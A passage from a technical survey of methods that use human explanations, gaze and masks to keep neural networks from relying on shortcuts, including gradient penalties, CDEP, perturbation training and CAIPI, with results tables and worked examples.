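Piland and colleagues also pointed out that a network with two classes could match a person's map without using the evidence the person marked, because its decision depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose a person marks the eyes as the evidence that a face is synthetic. The network could raise its "synthetic" map around the eyes to match, but raise its "real" map there by the same amount, and the eyes would have no effect on the decision.

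They tried three remedies. *Difference salience* trains the difference between the two maps to match the human map. *Per-class salience* trains the correct class's map to match the human map and the other class's map to match the inverse of the human map. *Contrast salience* also trains the correct class's map to match the human map, but trains the other class's map towards the inverse of the network's own map for the correct class. The table shows the average AUC of ten networks for each task, or for each type of attack in the iris task.

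| Task | Correct class's map only | Difference | Per-class | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces | 0.602 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.609 |
| Iris attacks | 0.786 | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.790 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.866 | 0.857 | 0.856 | 0.855 |

An iris attack is an attempt to fool an eye scanner, for example with a printed photograph or a patterned contact lens. The iris networks had to detect a type of attack missing from their training data. Two of the remedies made them worse, and the third's gain of 0.004 is far smaller than the spread of 0.09 between runs. Piland and colleagues note that people also find this task hard and can struggle to tell which parts of the iris matter. If so, the human maps may have been a poor guide.

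The improvement on faces was also uneven. Some of the synthetic training faces came from the generator StyleGAN2. With difference salience, AUC rose from 0.713 to 0.804 on new StyleGAN2 faces and by at least 0.07 on faces from closely related generators. It fell on faces from two other generators, and for one of these it was below chance with or without difference salience. Most of the benefit was therefore on fakes that resembled those in training. The experiment also had no network trained without human maps, so it measures the effect of the remedies but not the value of the maps themselves.

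### Gaze from a robot's operator

Operators who demonstrate a task to a robot look at the objects they are about to handle, and an eye tracker can record their gaze as they work. In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language-action model on six tasks for a two-armed robot, with 200 demonstrations per task. The operators wore a virtual reality headset with a built-in eye tracker.

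One version of the model learned without gaze. A second had an extra loss that moved its internal attention closer to the operator's gaze. For the third, the researchers drew a crosshair at the gaze point on the camera image and left the model's design unchanged. When the robot works alone, a small separate network uses the latest three frames and the instruction to predict where the operator would look, and the crosshair is drawn at that point. The table shows success rates over 50 attempts.

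| Task | No gaze (%) | Attention loss (%) | Crosshair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 38 | 60 | 72 |
| Stack cubes in order | 30 | 44 | 52 |
| Clear a table | 16 | 8 | 44 |
| Fold a towel | 42 | 20 | 44 |
| Put a toilet roll on a spindle | 18 | 44 | 72 |
| Catch a rolling ball | 14 | 24 | 52 |
| Mean | 26.3 | 33.3 | 56.0 |

On the bowls task, Zhou and colleagues also ran the crosshair model with the crosshair removed. Success fell from 72 to 58 per cent, about the same as with the attention loss. This suggests that the robot benefited both from training with the cue and from getting an updated one at each moment. But with 50 attempts, a 14-point drop could be due to chance. Some failures may also have come from the unfamiliar input, since every image the model saw during fine-tuning had a crosshair. Each model was trained only once.

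In the ball task, predicted human gaze helped more than a simple marker on the ball. A crosshair on the ball's current position gave 12 per cent success, no better than no cue. A crosshair on its calculated future position gave 38 per cent, and predicted gaze gave 52 per cent. Operators' gaze during the demonstrations revealed part of their plan, because their eyes settled near the place where they would catch the ball about 0.9 seconds before their arm moved. The ball arrived there about 0.5 seconds after the movement began.

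The crosshair's advantage over the attention loss may be partly a matter of settings. Zhou and colleagues took that loss from earlier work with synthetic gaze and kept its original weight. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, show how much the weight matters. They recorded 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks by 20 people, who steered a robot while watching its cameras on an eye-tracking screen. Their loss is

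$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, S)$$

where G is the distribution of the operator's gaze over the patches of the image and S is the model's attention over the same patches. On six tasks, the average success rate was 59.5 per cent without gaze and 73.5 with λ at 0.001. At 0.01 it was 58.0, so a tenfold increase in the weight was enough to remove the whole gain. At 10 it fell to 38.0.

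With the low weight, average success over 18 tasks rose from 48.1 to 58.6 per cent, with 100 attempts per task for each model. In half of these attempts, the researchers moved objects, changed their appearance or added new distractors, and success rose by about as much, from 40.3 to 50.3 per cent. The loss also helped a second robot model, OpenVLA, whose average over six tasks rose from 45.2 to 55.7 per cent. On the same tasks, the original model, π0.5, improved from 51.0 to 66.0 per cent. The gain was therefore not limited to one model, though two models are a small sample of architectures.

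Pani and colleagues also trained with false gaze targets. Success fell from 59.5 per cent without gaze to 49.5 per cent when the target was spread evenly over the image, and to 55.5 per cent when it was always the centre. Arbitrary targets therefore did harm here, unlike in the tests of HINT with irrelevant regions. Training with gaze predicted by a program raised success to 67.2 per cent, a gain over half as large as that from real gaze. The real targets were also imperfect, because operators saw one camera view at a time and the researchers had to calculate where the same point lay in the others. This calculation failed for between a fifth and a third of the targets in the wrist cameras' views, and the researchers used the centre instead.

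### Following all of the gaze, or only some of it

People solving a problem from a picture also look at things that turn out to be useless. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) recorded eye movements in 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched crowded scenes. They used the recordings to train a *vision-language model*, which gives written answers to questions about images. They trained it to write out its reasoning and attach a position in the image to each step.

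Eye movements don't include written reasoning, so the researchers had a larger model write it from the image, the question and a list of fixations, without the answer. They discarded the attempts that the larger model flagged as wrong, repetitive or inconsistent, and fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the rest. In different versions, they had the larger model write a step for every fixation, write steps for a subset, or treat the list as a flexible prior, choosing some fixations and adding places of its own. In one control, the larger model received no fixations, and in another it received fixations from a different trial.

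Accuracy in the table is the average over six public tests. Alignment measures how well the positions in the model's reasoning predict people's fixations, in bits per fixation. An alignment of one bit means that the real fixations are, on average, about twice as probable under the model's positions as under a uniform guess. Predicting half of the human data from the other half gives 1.97 bits. Before fine-tuning, the small model had an accuracy of 55.5 per cent and an alignment of 0.46. The last two columns show results after further reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and proper formatting and did not use gaze.

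| Use of gaze | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | Alignment | Accuracy after reinforcement learning (%) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
| A subset | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| Flexible prior | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |
| No gaze | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
| Another trial's fixations | 55.8 | 0.01 | – | – |

Using every fixation gave the closest alignment after fine-tuning but barely improved accuracy. The model often returned to places it had already examined and repeated itself in loops. Using a subset raised accuracy by 6.9 points, and the flexible prior added another 2.5. The order was the same for two other small models after fine-tuning.

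Fixations from the wrong trial produced the same accuracy as the full set of real ones. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from having to justify a long list of given places, relevant or not.

A fixation can mean that a person has found what she wanted, is ruling out a distractor, or is checking something again. Its coordinates don't show which. People also look back at a chart's legend because that can be easier than remembering it. Sarch and colleagues argue that current models lack these limits of human attention and memory, so there is little point in copying all the eye movements those limits cause.

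Gaze also leaves out some of the evidence that people use. The flexible prior had an advantage over a subset in counting (68.4 per cent accuracy against 63.1) and searching (52.9 against 50.6), but not on charts. A likely reason is that people can count several objects in a single glance, so a model restricted to their fixations lacks positions for some of them. The flexible prior lets the model add those positions.

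Gaze contributed little to accuracy. Fine-tuning on the larger model's reasoning without gaze had raised accuracy from 55.5 to 64.2 per cent. The flexible prior added another 1.1 points, but this difference disappeared after reinforcement learning. The two models still reasoned differently. Another language model rated 84.1 per cent of the positions as on or near the thing the step described with gaze training, compared with 79.8 per cent without it. Its ratings mostly agreed with those of two people. The gaze-trained model also looked around more before answering, while the other tended to settle on an answer early and spend more of its reasoning checking it.

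## Penalising a network for using the wrong evidence

People can often recognise wrong evidence more easily than they can describe all the right evidence. A radiologist may struggle to outline everything in an X-ray that points to pneumonia, but she can quickly mark the metal token in the corner as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues turned such marks into a training loss that makes the network less sensitive to irrelevant features. They chose not to make it more sensitive to relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients on good evidence should be.

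### The "right for the right reasons" loss

For every training example n and every input feature d, such as a pixel, an annotation A is 1 if the feature should not matter and 0 otherwise. The loss has three terms:

$$L = \sum_{n,k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where ŷ is the predicted probability of class k and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The last term is *weight decay*, which keeps the weights θ small.

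The middle term contains the human signal. It takes the gradient of the summed log probabilities of all classes with respect to the input. Multiplying this gradient by A removes the features that nobody objected to, and the loss then squares and sums what is left. Gao and colleagues point out that human marks are hard to match to a network's maps because the marks are usually all-or-nothing while the maps have continuous values. The penalty avoids this problem because its target is always zero.

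Ross and colleagues found that the gradient of the summed log probabilities worked best in practice. Unlike the gradient of a probability, it does not fade when the network is confident.

The mask can differ between examples, so a corner pixel can be irrelevant in one X-ray and part of a lung in another. If the mask covers every feature, the penalty discourages sensitivity to the whole input. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, reports that this made networks harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake.

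A mask can only mark a feature as irrelevant, which is not always the right correction. Ross and colleagues describe a model that had learned that asthma lowers the risk for pneumonia patients, a real pattern that arose because hospitals gave asthmatic patients more intensive care. Masking asthma would remove the dangerous rule, but the model would then ignore a condition that raises the risk.

### A worked example

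Suppose a network has two inputs, a true cue and a shortcut, and both equal 1 in training. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a *logit*, z, which the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns into the probability of the correct answer. With weights (1, 1) the network uses both inputs equally, and with (2, 0) it uses only the true cue. Both give a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88, so the task loss, here cross-entropy, is 0.13 either way and does not distinguish between them. Weight decay slightly favours (1, 1), which uses the shortcut, because its squared weights add up to 2 instead of 4.

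With two classes, the sum of the logarithms is ln p + ln(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to the shortcut is (1 − 2p) times the shortcut's weight. For the weights (1, 1), this derivative is −0.76, and the penalty is its square, 0.58. For (2, 0), the penalty is 0. The weight decay term is lower for (1, 1) than for (2, 0), but only by 0.0002 with the factor of 0.0001 that Ross and colleagues used, so even with a very small λ₁ the penalty would outweigh this difference.

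The benefit appears when the shortcut flips to −1. The logit of the network with weights (1, 1) drops to 0, so it gives each class a probability of 0.5. With weights (2, 0), the logit is still 2.

The formula also shows how too large a penalty can ruin a network. The factor 1 − 2p is zero when p is 0.5, so a network can avoid the penalty by predicting 0.5, whatever its weights are. Ross and colleagues found that networks did no better than chance when λ₁ was too high.

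### Tests with planted shortcuts

The best-known test uses MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues made a version called Decoy MNIST by placing a grey square in a random corner of each picture. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training digits right but only 55 per cent of the test digits. Penalising the gradients inside the squares restored test accuracy to about 96 per cent, the level for digits without squares.

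A second test combined measurements of tumours with four measurements of flowers that also revealed the label. Accuracy was 92 per cent with the flower measurements and 81 per cent when the researchers removed them from the test data. After training with the penalty, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

The third test used pictures of five by five pixels that two rules could classify, one based on the corners and the other on the middle of the top row. Without a penalty, networks always learned the corner rule. Penalising reliance on the corners made them learn the other rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated pictures, 5 per cent of the data. When every training batch included annotated pictures, 50 were enough. Masks also reduced the number of labelled examples needed. With every pixel except the corners masked, a network reached 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100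 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks.

In all three tests, the researchers knew exactly where the shortcut was and a program could supply perfect masks. The results therefore show that the loss can remove a known shortcut, but not how well people would find and mark one.

### Finding other explanations without annotations

Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure for when nobody knows which evidence is wrong. They train a network normally and compute its input gradients on all the training examples. They then mask every feature whose gradient is at least 67 per cent of the largest and train a new network with this mask, so that it has to classify the examples in a different way. They add the features with the new network's strongest gradients to the mask and repeat the process until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

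On the five-by-five pictures, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third could only guess, which was the right outcome because the data contained only two rules. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but in the last rounds some networks used the grey squares again.

The procedure produces several candidate networks, and a person still has to choose among them. In these experiments, test data without the shortcut showed which network was best. In practice, an expert would have to judge from the explanations, but this is less work than annotating thousands of examples.

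### What other methods penalise

Penalising gradients requires gradient descent to compute the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed, according to Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) in *Interpretations are Useful*. Explaining predictions with LIME, which tests many partly hidden copies of the input, would be far slower than using gradients. In Ross and colleagues' tests, LIME took 1.54 seconds to explain one Decoy MNIST picture, while an input gradient took 0.000045 seconds.

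Several methods keep the same kind of loss but penalise something else. *GradMask* (2019) stays close to the original, penalising gradients outside a doctor's outline of a lesion. Another version penalises Grad-CAM values in the marked region, which limits it to convolutional networks. *Right for Better Reasons* (2021) uses *influence functions*, which estimate how slightly changing a training example would have changed the trained network. Influence functions also need second derivatives, and Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, found them very demanding to compute and hard to tune. *Attribution priors* (2019) penalise maps that break a general rule, for example that neighbouring pixels should have similar importance. They use *expected gradients*, which average gradients at points between the input and other examples.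 Rieger and colleagues could not run this method on their medical images because it was too slow and used too much memory.

Rieger and colleagues' method, CDEP, penalises the contribution of a whole group of marked features. It relies on *contextual decomposition*, which splits the values in each layer into a part from the marked features and a part from everything else. The features' contribution is their part of the final score. Computing it takes only a forward pass, so ordinary backpropagation can train the network with little extra memory.

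Working with groups of pixels also lets CDEP penalise the contributions of individual pixels while leaving combinations alone. Rieger and colleagues used this in a test where every digit had its own colour in training and the colours were inverted in the test pictures. They penalised individual pixels because a single pixel reveals colour but not shape. Accuracy rose from 0.2 to 31.0 per cent, though the network still misclassified most of the test pictures. With penalties on input gradients, accuracy stayed at 0.2 per cent, and with expected gradients it reached 10.0 per cent, the level of random guessing.

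CDEP helped only slightly on real photographs. ISIC is a collection of skin images in which about half of the benign lesions, but none of the cancers, have a coloured patch beside them. On test images without patches, CDEP raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving the images with patches out of the training data gave 0.88. The gradient penalty lowered the AUC to 0.75, although memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and try few settings.

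Friedrich and colleagues compared the methods on decoy digits and a similar set of clothing pictures. They also tried arbitrary masks, which should make little difference if a method depends on what people mark. The last two columns show how these masks changed accuracy relative to ordinary training.

| Training | Digits (%) | Clothing (%) | Digits, arbitrary masks (points) | Clothing, arbitrary masks (points) |
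|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.9 | 58.3 | – | – |
| Input gradients | 98.8 | 89.4 | +3.3 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 78.6 | −4.2 | +7.9 |
| Influence functions | 99.1 | 87.6 | −22.1 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | +17.8 | +12.2 |

The network scored 98.8 and 89.1 per cent without decoys, so the input-gradient penalty removed the whole effect of the shortcut in both collections. The penalty also gained little from arbitrary masks and needed only a few dozen correct ones. CDEP gained almost as much on digits from arbitrary masks as from correct ones, which suggests that its improvement there had little to do with the marked region. On a set of ISIC images, none of these methods raised accuracy above the 88.4 per cent reached by ordinary training. HINT, which rewards the right evidence instead of penalising the wrong, did not help on the clothing pictures either.

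Choosing λ₁ is difficult for all these methods, because networks that use a shortcut score better on validation data that contain it. Ross and colleagues therefore choose λ₁ to balance the sizes of the two loss terms. In their tests, setting λ₁ wrong by a factor of ten did not significantly affect accuracy.

### Why a small gradient does not prove independence

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of each explanation fell on the decoy. On digits, training with the input-gradient penalty reduced this score from 23.1 to 0.0 per cent when they measured it with input gradients, but only from 38.7 to 13.3 per cent with Grad-CAM and from 59.8 to 32.1 per cent with LIME. The network also reached normal test accuracy, so Grad-CAM and LIME may have overstated how much it still relied on the decoy. The zero score cannot confirm this, because the penalty trained the network to reduce that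 same measure.

The gradient penalty can be zero even when a network relies entirely on the shortcut, because a gradient describes only what happens very close to a training example. Suppose a network ignores the true cue and sets its logit to 2 when the shortcut is positive and −2 when it is negative. The gradient of this step function is zero everywhere except at the jump. In training the shortcut is always 1, so the penalty is 0 and the probability of the correct answer is 0.88, the same as for the ideal weights (2, 0). When the shortcut flips to −1, the probability falls to 0.12.

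Real networks can closely approximate such a function. Many use units that output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of these units can produce a logit that stays flat at −2, rises steeply around zero, and then stays flat at 2.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) used the gradient penalty to train a small network with two inputs, one of which was irrelevant. The boundary between the classes did not depend on the irrelevant input near any training point, but it curved between the points, so the input still affected the answer. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary by making the whole function smoother.

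They also proved a result for *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that infer a function from data points. Even if the function's derivative with respect to the shortcut is zero at every training point, its output still changes when the shortcut changes. The size of this change shrinks only if the function is very smooth overall, which reduces accuracy because it also makes the model less responsive to the true cue. The proof does not cover neural networks, but the experiment with the small network showed the same pattern.

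### Training on altered shortcuts

Heo and colleagues' remedy is to change the marked features during training and require the network to give the right answer anyway. For an example x with label y and mask m, the loss is

$$\ell\bigl(f(x),y\bigr) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_d|\le\kappa}\ell\bigl(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),\,y\bigr)$$

where ε is a change of at most κ in each feature, and multiplying it by the mask confines it to the marked features. The second term is the loss for the most harmful change.

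With κ = 2, the shortcut in the earlier example can take any value from −1 to 3. The worst loss is 0.13 for the weights (2, 0), 0.69 for (1, 1) and 2.13 for the step function, so training strongly favours the network that ignores the shortcut. But with κ = 0.5, the shortcut never falls below 0.5, and the step function's worst loss is still as low as that of (2, 0). The method therefore protects only against changes no larger than those used in training.

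Finding the worst change exactly is too difficult for most networks, so the researchers tried three approximations. They averaged the loss over random changes, used gradients to search for a harmful change, and calculated *interval bounds*, the lowest and highest values each unit could take. In the example with weights (1, 1), a shortcut between −1 and 3 gives a logit between 0 and 4, and the network trains on the worse end. These intervals become too wide in deep networks, so Heo and colleagues recommend this method only for small networks.

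The table shows *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group of test images the network handles worst. In this harder version of the decoy digits, the decoy filled half the picture. The leaf pictures showed healthy and diseased plants on backgrounds that also revealed which were diseased, and the skin images came from ISIC.

| Training | Decoy digits (%) | Leaves (%) | Skin images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
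| Labels only | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| CDEP | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Random changes | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Search for harmful changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

Randomly altering the irrelevant features during training worked poorly on its own when there were many of them. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model in which D irrelevant features all equal the correct answer, and one relevant feature equals it plus noise with variance 1/K. Training with random changes gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(D + K). If K is 10, that weight is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features but only 0.025 with 390, about half the pixels in a digit image. The gradient penalty instead suppressed too much,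 reducing sensitivity to the digit as well as to the decoy on the decoy digits. Combining the two methods corrected both problems.

The results on real images call for some caution. In the leaf test, the researchers replaced the background with a uniform colour, so any method that drew the network's attention away from the background would do well. On the skin images, combining search with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9 to 69.6 per cent, but the share of cancers that the network recognised fell from 79.6 to 70.4 per cent, and to 63.2 per cent with the gradient penalty alone. The worst-group score can therefore rise while the network misses more cancers. For the digits, the researchers chose their settings using validation pictures with misleading decoys. A developer who doesn't know how the shortcut will change may not have such pictures.

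### Keeping the gradient small over a whole region

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, returned to penalising gradients, but over a region around each training example. Their penalty is

$$\lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<\epsilon}\bigl\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\bigr\rVert$$

This is the network's largest gradient with respect to the marked features when those features change by less than ε. Limiting it prevents the failure shown by the step function, because if the gradient never exceeds δ in that region, the output cannot change by more than δ times the distance moved.

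The maximum again has to be approximate. Suppose that, in the two-unit version of the step function, the logit rises only as the shortcut goes from −0.1 to 0.1, and the shortcut can vary from −1 to 3. A single random sample has a 5 per cent chance of landing on the slope, and 20 samples would all miss it about a third of the time. Interval bounds cover every value in the region, so they cannot miss the slope, but they may overestimate the gradient.

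The table again shows worst-group accuracy. The decoy skin images had planted coloured patches. The digits had only small squares in the corners, so these figures are not comparable with those of Heo and colleagues.

| Training | Decoy digits (%) | Decoy skin images (%) | Leaves (%) | ISIC skin images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 22.39 | 48.39 | 52.53 | 51.66 |
| Gradient penalty at the example | 85.43 | 68.32 | 64.80 | 63.00 |
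| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 88.05 | 70.13 | 75.97 | 70.91 |
| Region, random samples | 88.92 | 69.47 | 66.45 | 78.15 |
| Region, search | 89.51 | 70.47 | 79.20 | 66.65 |
| Region, interval bounds | 94.70 | 78.11 | 82.25 | 71.52 |

The version with interval bounds did best on three of the four collections. On ISIC, random sampling had the highest average, but results with interval bounds varied by about nine points between runs, so the ranking there is uncertain. The interval version was also sensitive to the network's design, and its accuracy dropped rapidly when the researchers changed the number of layers.

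Ghitu and colleagues found further evidence that the original penalty relies on weight decay. On the decoy digits, the accuracy of earlier methods depended heavily on the amount of weight decay and hardly at all on how many training examples had masks. They suspect that weight decay produced much of the improvement that earlier studies credited to explanations. Their interval version needed no weight decay on this task and failed only when it had no masks.

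They also added errors to the masks to imitate human mistakes. Masks that were too large did the most harm, because they also penalised the network for using good evidence. Shifted and misplaced masks also reduced accuracy, while masks that were too small did little harm. An annotator who is unsure where a shortcut ends should therefore mark too little rather than too much.

None of these losses deals with a shortcut that nobody has marked. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that a network prevented from using one shortcut may rely more on another. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised a network for using the coloured patches in skin images, its maps began to highlight the dark corners of the photographs, a possible shortcut the researchers had not known about.

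### The same losses on text

When the features are words, a network represents each one as a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and the penalty applies to the gradient with respect to the embeddings of the marked words. A developer could use a human rationale with this loss by masking every word outside the rationale. That would be risky because people may leave out words that matter, and making the mask too large was the most harmful error in the image tests.

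Most experiments have used planted words. Rieger and colleagues added a word to film reviews that indicated whether each was positive or negative, then used CDEP to reduce that word's contribution to the network's predictions. When the words were "text" for positive reviews and "video" for negative ones, CDEP raised accuracy on reviews without this pattern from 56.6 to 75.4 per cent. Accuracy rose from 57.8 to 68.2 per cent with "the" and "a", and from 64.2 to 78.0 per cent with "he" and "she".

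Ghitu and colleagues put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In the test reviews, they inserted one of the two words at random. BERT, a pretrained language network, scored 50.0 per cent on average and 0.1 per cent on the worse of the two classes, so it classified nearly every review the same way. The ordinary gradient penalty raised the average to 71.4 per cent, and penalising gradients over a region raised it to 86.8 per cent.

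The region has to be different for text, because a tiny change to an embedding does not usually produce another word. Ghitu and colleagues therefore tried replacing each suspect word with others from a list of such words, and chose the replacement that gave the largest gradient. This method needs a good list, which a program had compiled for them. There is less reason to expect gains from rationales that people write for ordinary text. Rieger and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on such rationales improved a network's explanations but not its accuracy.

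## Showing explanations to people and asking them to correct them

In most tests of gradient penalties, the researchers planted the shortcut themselves, so a program could mark it perfectly. With an ordinary dataset, someone first has to find out what the network is using. *Explanatory interactive learning* is a training loop designed for this, in which a person reviews the model's predictions and explanations and corrects both, and the model retrains on the corrections.

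### The loop and its three cases

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, based the loop on *active learning*, in which a program saves annotators' time by choosing which examples they label, usually those the model is least certain about. In ordinary active learning, the person sees the example but not the model's prediction.

The program also starts each round of the new loop by choosing an example. The model predicts its label, and an attribution method (LIME in Teso and Kersting's tests) explains the prediction. The person looks at the example, the prediction and the explanation together and corrects what is wrong. The program then adds the example and the corrections to the training data and retrains the model. The loop ends when the model is good enough or the planned rounds are finished.

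If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the right label. The explanation must then be wrong too, but Teso and Kersting don't ask her to correct it. The remaining case, a prediction that is right for the wrong reasons, is new to active learning. Suppose the pneumonia network diagnoses an X-ray correctly but its explanation highlights the metal token. Another label would add nothing, so the person marks the parts that the explanation wrongly highlights.

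This case is less likely to come up when the program picks uncertain examples, because a network is often confident about images where a shortcut works well.

### Turning "irrelevant" into new examples

Teso and Kersting's algorithm, CAIPI, changes the training data rather than the loss. For each part of an example that a person marks as irrelevant, CAIPI adds several copies of the example with that part altered and the label unchanged. These copies are *counterexamples* to the rule that the part determines the answer. CAIPI works with any model that can learn from examples, including models without gradients.

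Suppose the example is a small picture of a boot with a grey square in one corner, and in the training data the shade of the square depends on the type of clothing. The network correctly classifies the picture as a boot, but LIME highlights the square as well as the sole. The person marks the square. CAIPI then makes three copies of the picture, fills the square in each with random shades, labels them all "boot", and adds them to the training data along with the original. A network that relies on the shade will get some of the copies wrong, while one that relies on the shape of the boot will get them all right.

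In the two-input network from the previous section, the weights (1, 1), which use the shortcut, and (2, 0), which ignore it, have the same training loss of 0.13. If three copies set the shortcut to −1, 0 and 1, the losses for (1, 1) are 0.69, 0.31 and 0.13, a total of 1.13. The total for (2, 0) is only 0.38, so training now favours the network that ignores the shortcut. The copy at −1 also gives a high loss, 2.13, to the step function that the gradient penalty failed to penalise.

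Teso and Kersting suggest that CAIPI replace the marked part with random values, a fixed alternative, or the same part of another training example from the same class. The last option would do little against a shortcut that looks the same throughout a class, because the replacement would contain the same cue. CAIPI also changes only one marked part in each copy, so a cue that appears in two parts remains in one of them.

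Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on clothing pictures with such squares. Without corrections, a simple network classified 48 per cent of the test pictures correctly. Adding one altered copy of every training picture raised this to 82 per cent, and adding three copies raised it to 85 per cent, about the same as with the gradient penalty. A program that knew the positions of the squares corrected all the training pictures, tens of thousands of them, at once, so the experiment did not test a loop with a person in it.

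Marking a feature "irrelevant" is also an imprecise correction. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions*, point out that CAIPI pushes the feature's influence towards zero even if it should have mattered a little. In their method, the expert states how much the feature should have contributed. If a house is worth 300,000 and its extra rooms should account for 40,000 of that, the program adds a copy of the house with an average number of rooms and a price of 260,000. If the stated contribution is zero, the copy is the same as CAIPI's. This method would help with the earlier asthma and pneumonia example, where an expert would want to reverse a feature's effect instead of removing it.

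Michiels and colleagues report that training with their corrections required fewer examples than standard active learning or CAIPI. However, in most of their experiments the "expert" was a model that had access to the right feature contributions. They used human knowledge in only one experiment, which involved predicting who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, and that knowledge was their own. People may find it much harder to put a number on a feature's contribution than to say that the feature is irrelevant.

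Friedrich and colleagues describe CAIPI, the gradient penalties and related methods as variants of one loop built from common modules. They conclude that all the methods improve both accuracy and explanations, but in their tests the penalties raised accuracy only on the decoy pictures, not on real skin images. These comparisons used ready-made masks instead of feedback from a person.

### Diseased sugar beet leaves

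*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes how an expert found a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added to the data. To detect a fungal disease in sugar beet, the researchers cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, placed them on agar, a nutrient gel, and took 2,410 hyperspectral images, which record far more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. A network trained on these images reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and on infected leaves) of 99 per cent. This was suspiciously high, because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

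The researchers computed Grad-CAM maps for the test images and grouped similar maps. For healthy samples, the network used large areas of the leaf. For infected samples, it used the agar, even when the leaf had clear spots. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently, so the cue was real, but it would be useless for plants in a field.

A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and maps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers applied her rule to every image as a mask over everything outside the leaf, so she didn't have to mark images one by one. They retrained the network from its starting weights with a version of the gradient penalty that acts on the last convolutional layer. Afterwards the maps covered only leaf tissue, and for infected samples they often highlighted the spots.

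All the existing test images contained the shortcut, so Schramowski and colleagues made some without it by replacing the background. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the hyperspectral network.

| Background of the test images | Before correction (%) | After correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99 | 95 |
| Average of the training backgrounds | 81 | 87 |
| Average of the whole training images | 50 | 82 |

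With the third background, the original network did no better than guessing, while the corrected one still classified most leaves correctly. This is better evidence than the improved maps, because the researchers had chosen the penalty's strength by looking at the maps. But the corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points without the agar. It may still have used the background a little, or the blank surroundings may have been too different from its training images.

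The correction failed on ordinary colour versions of the same images. The colour network never completely stopped using the background at any of the penalty strengths the researchers tried, from 0.1 to 1,000, and its accuracy fell from 89 to 87 per cent. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which the colour images don't contain. A network can stop using a shortcut more easily if the data contain good evidence to replace it.

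In a smaller experiment in the same paper, a simulated user marked a source tag that appeared on photographs of horses. The network's maps stopped highlighting the tag, but accuracy across five classes fell from 78 to 73 per cent. A drop is expected when the test photographs also contain the tag, so the drop alone does not show whether the correction made the network better or worse.

### Gender classification from photographs

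Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tried the loop on a task with many possible shortcuts in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*. Networks that classify people as men or women often rely on objects or scenery that are more common in photographs of one group. The researchers labelled 1,830 photographs from COCO, a public collection that includes an outline of each person. They used these outlines as simulated corrections, treating everything outside the person as irrelevant.

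In each round, a program chose five photographs for correction, either ones on which the network was uncertain or ones it had classified correctly with over 90 per cent confidence. For CAIPI, the researchers made one, three or five copies of each photograph and distorted the background in the copies, for example by inverting its colours. They also tested a gradient penalty, both alone and combined with CAIPI.

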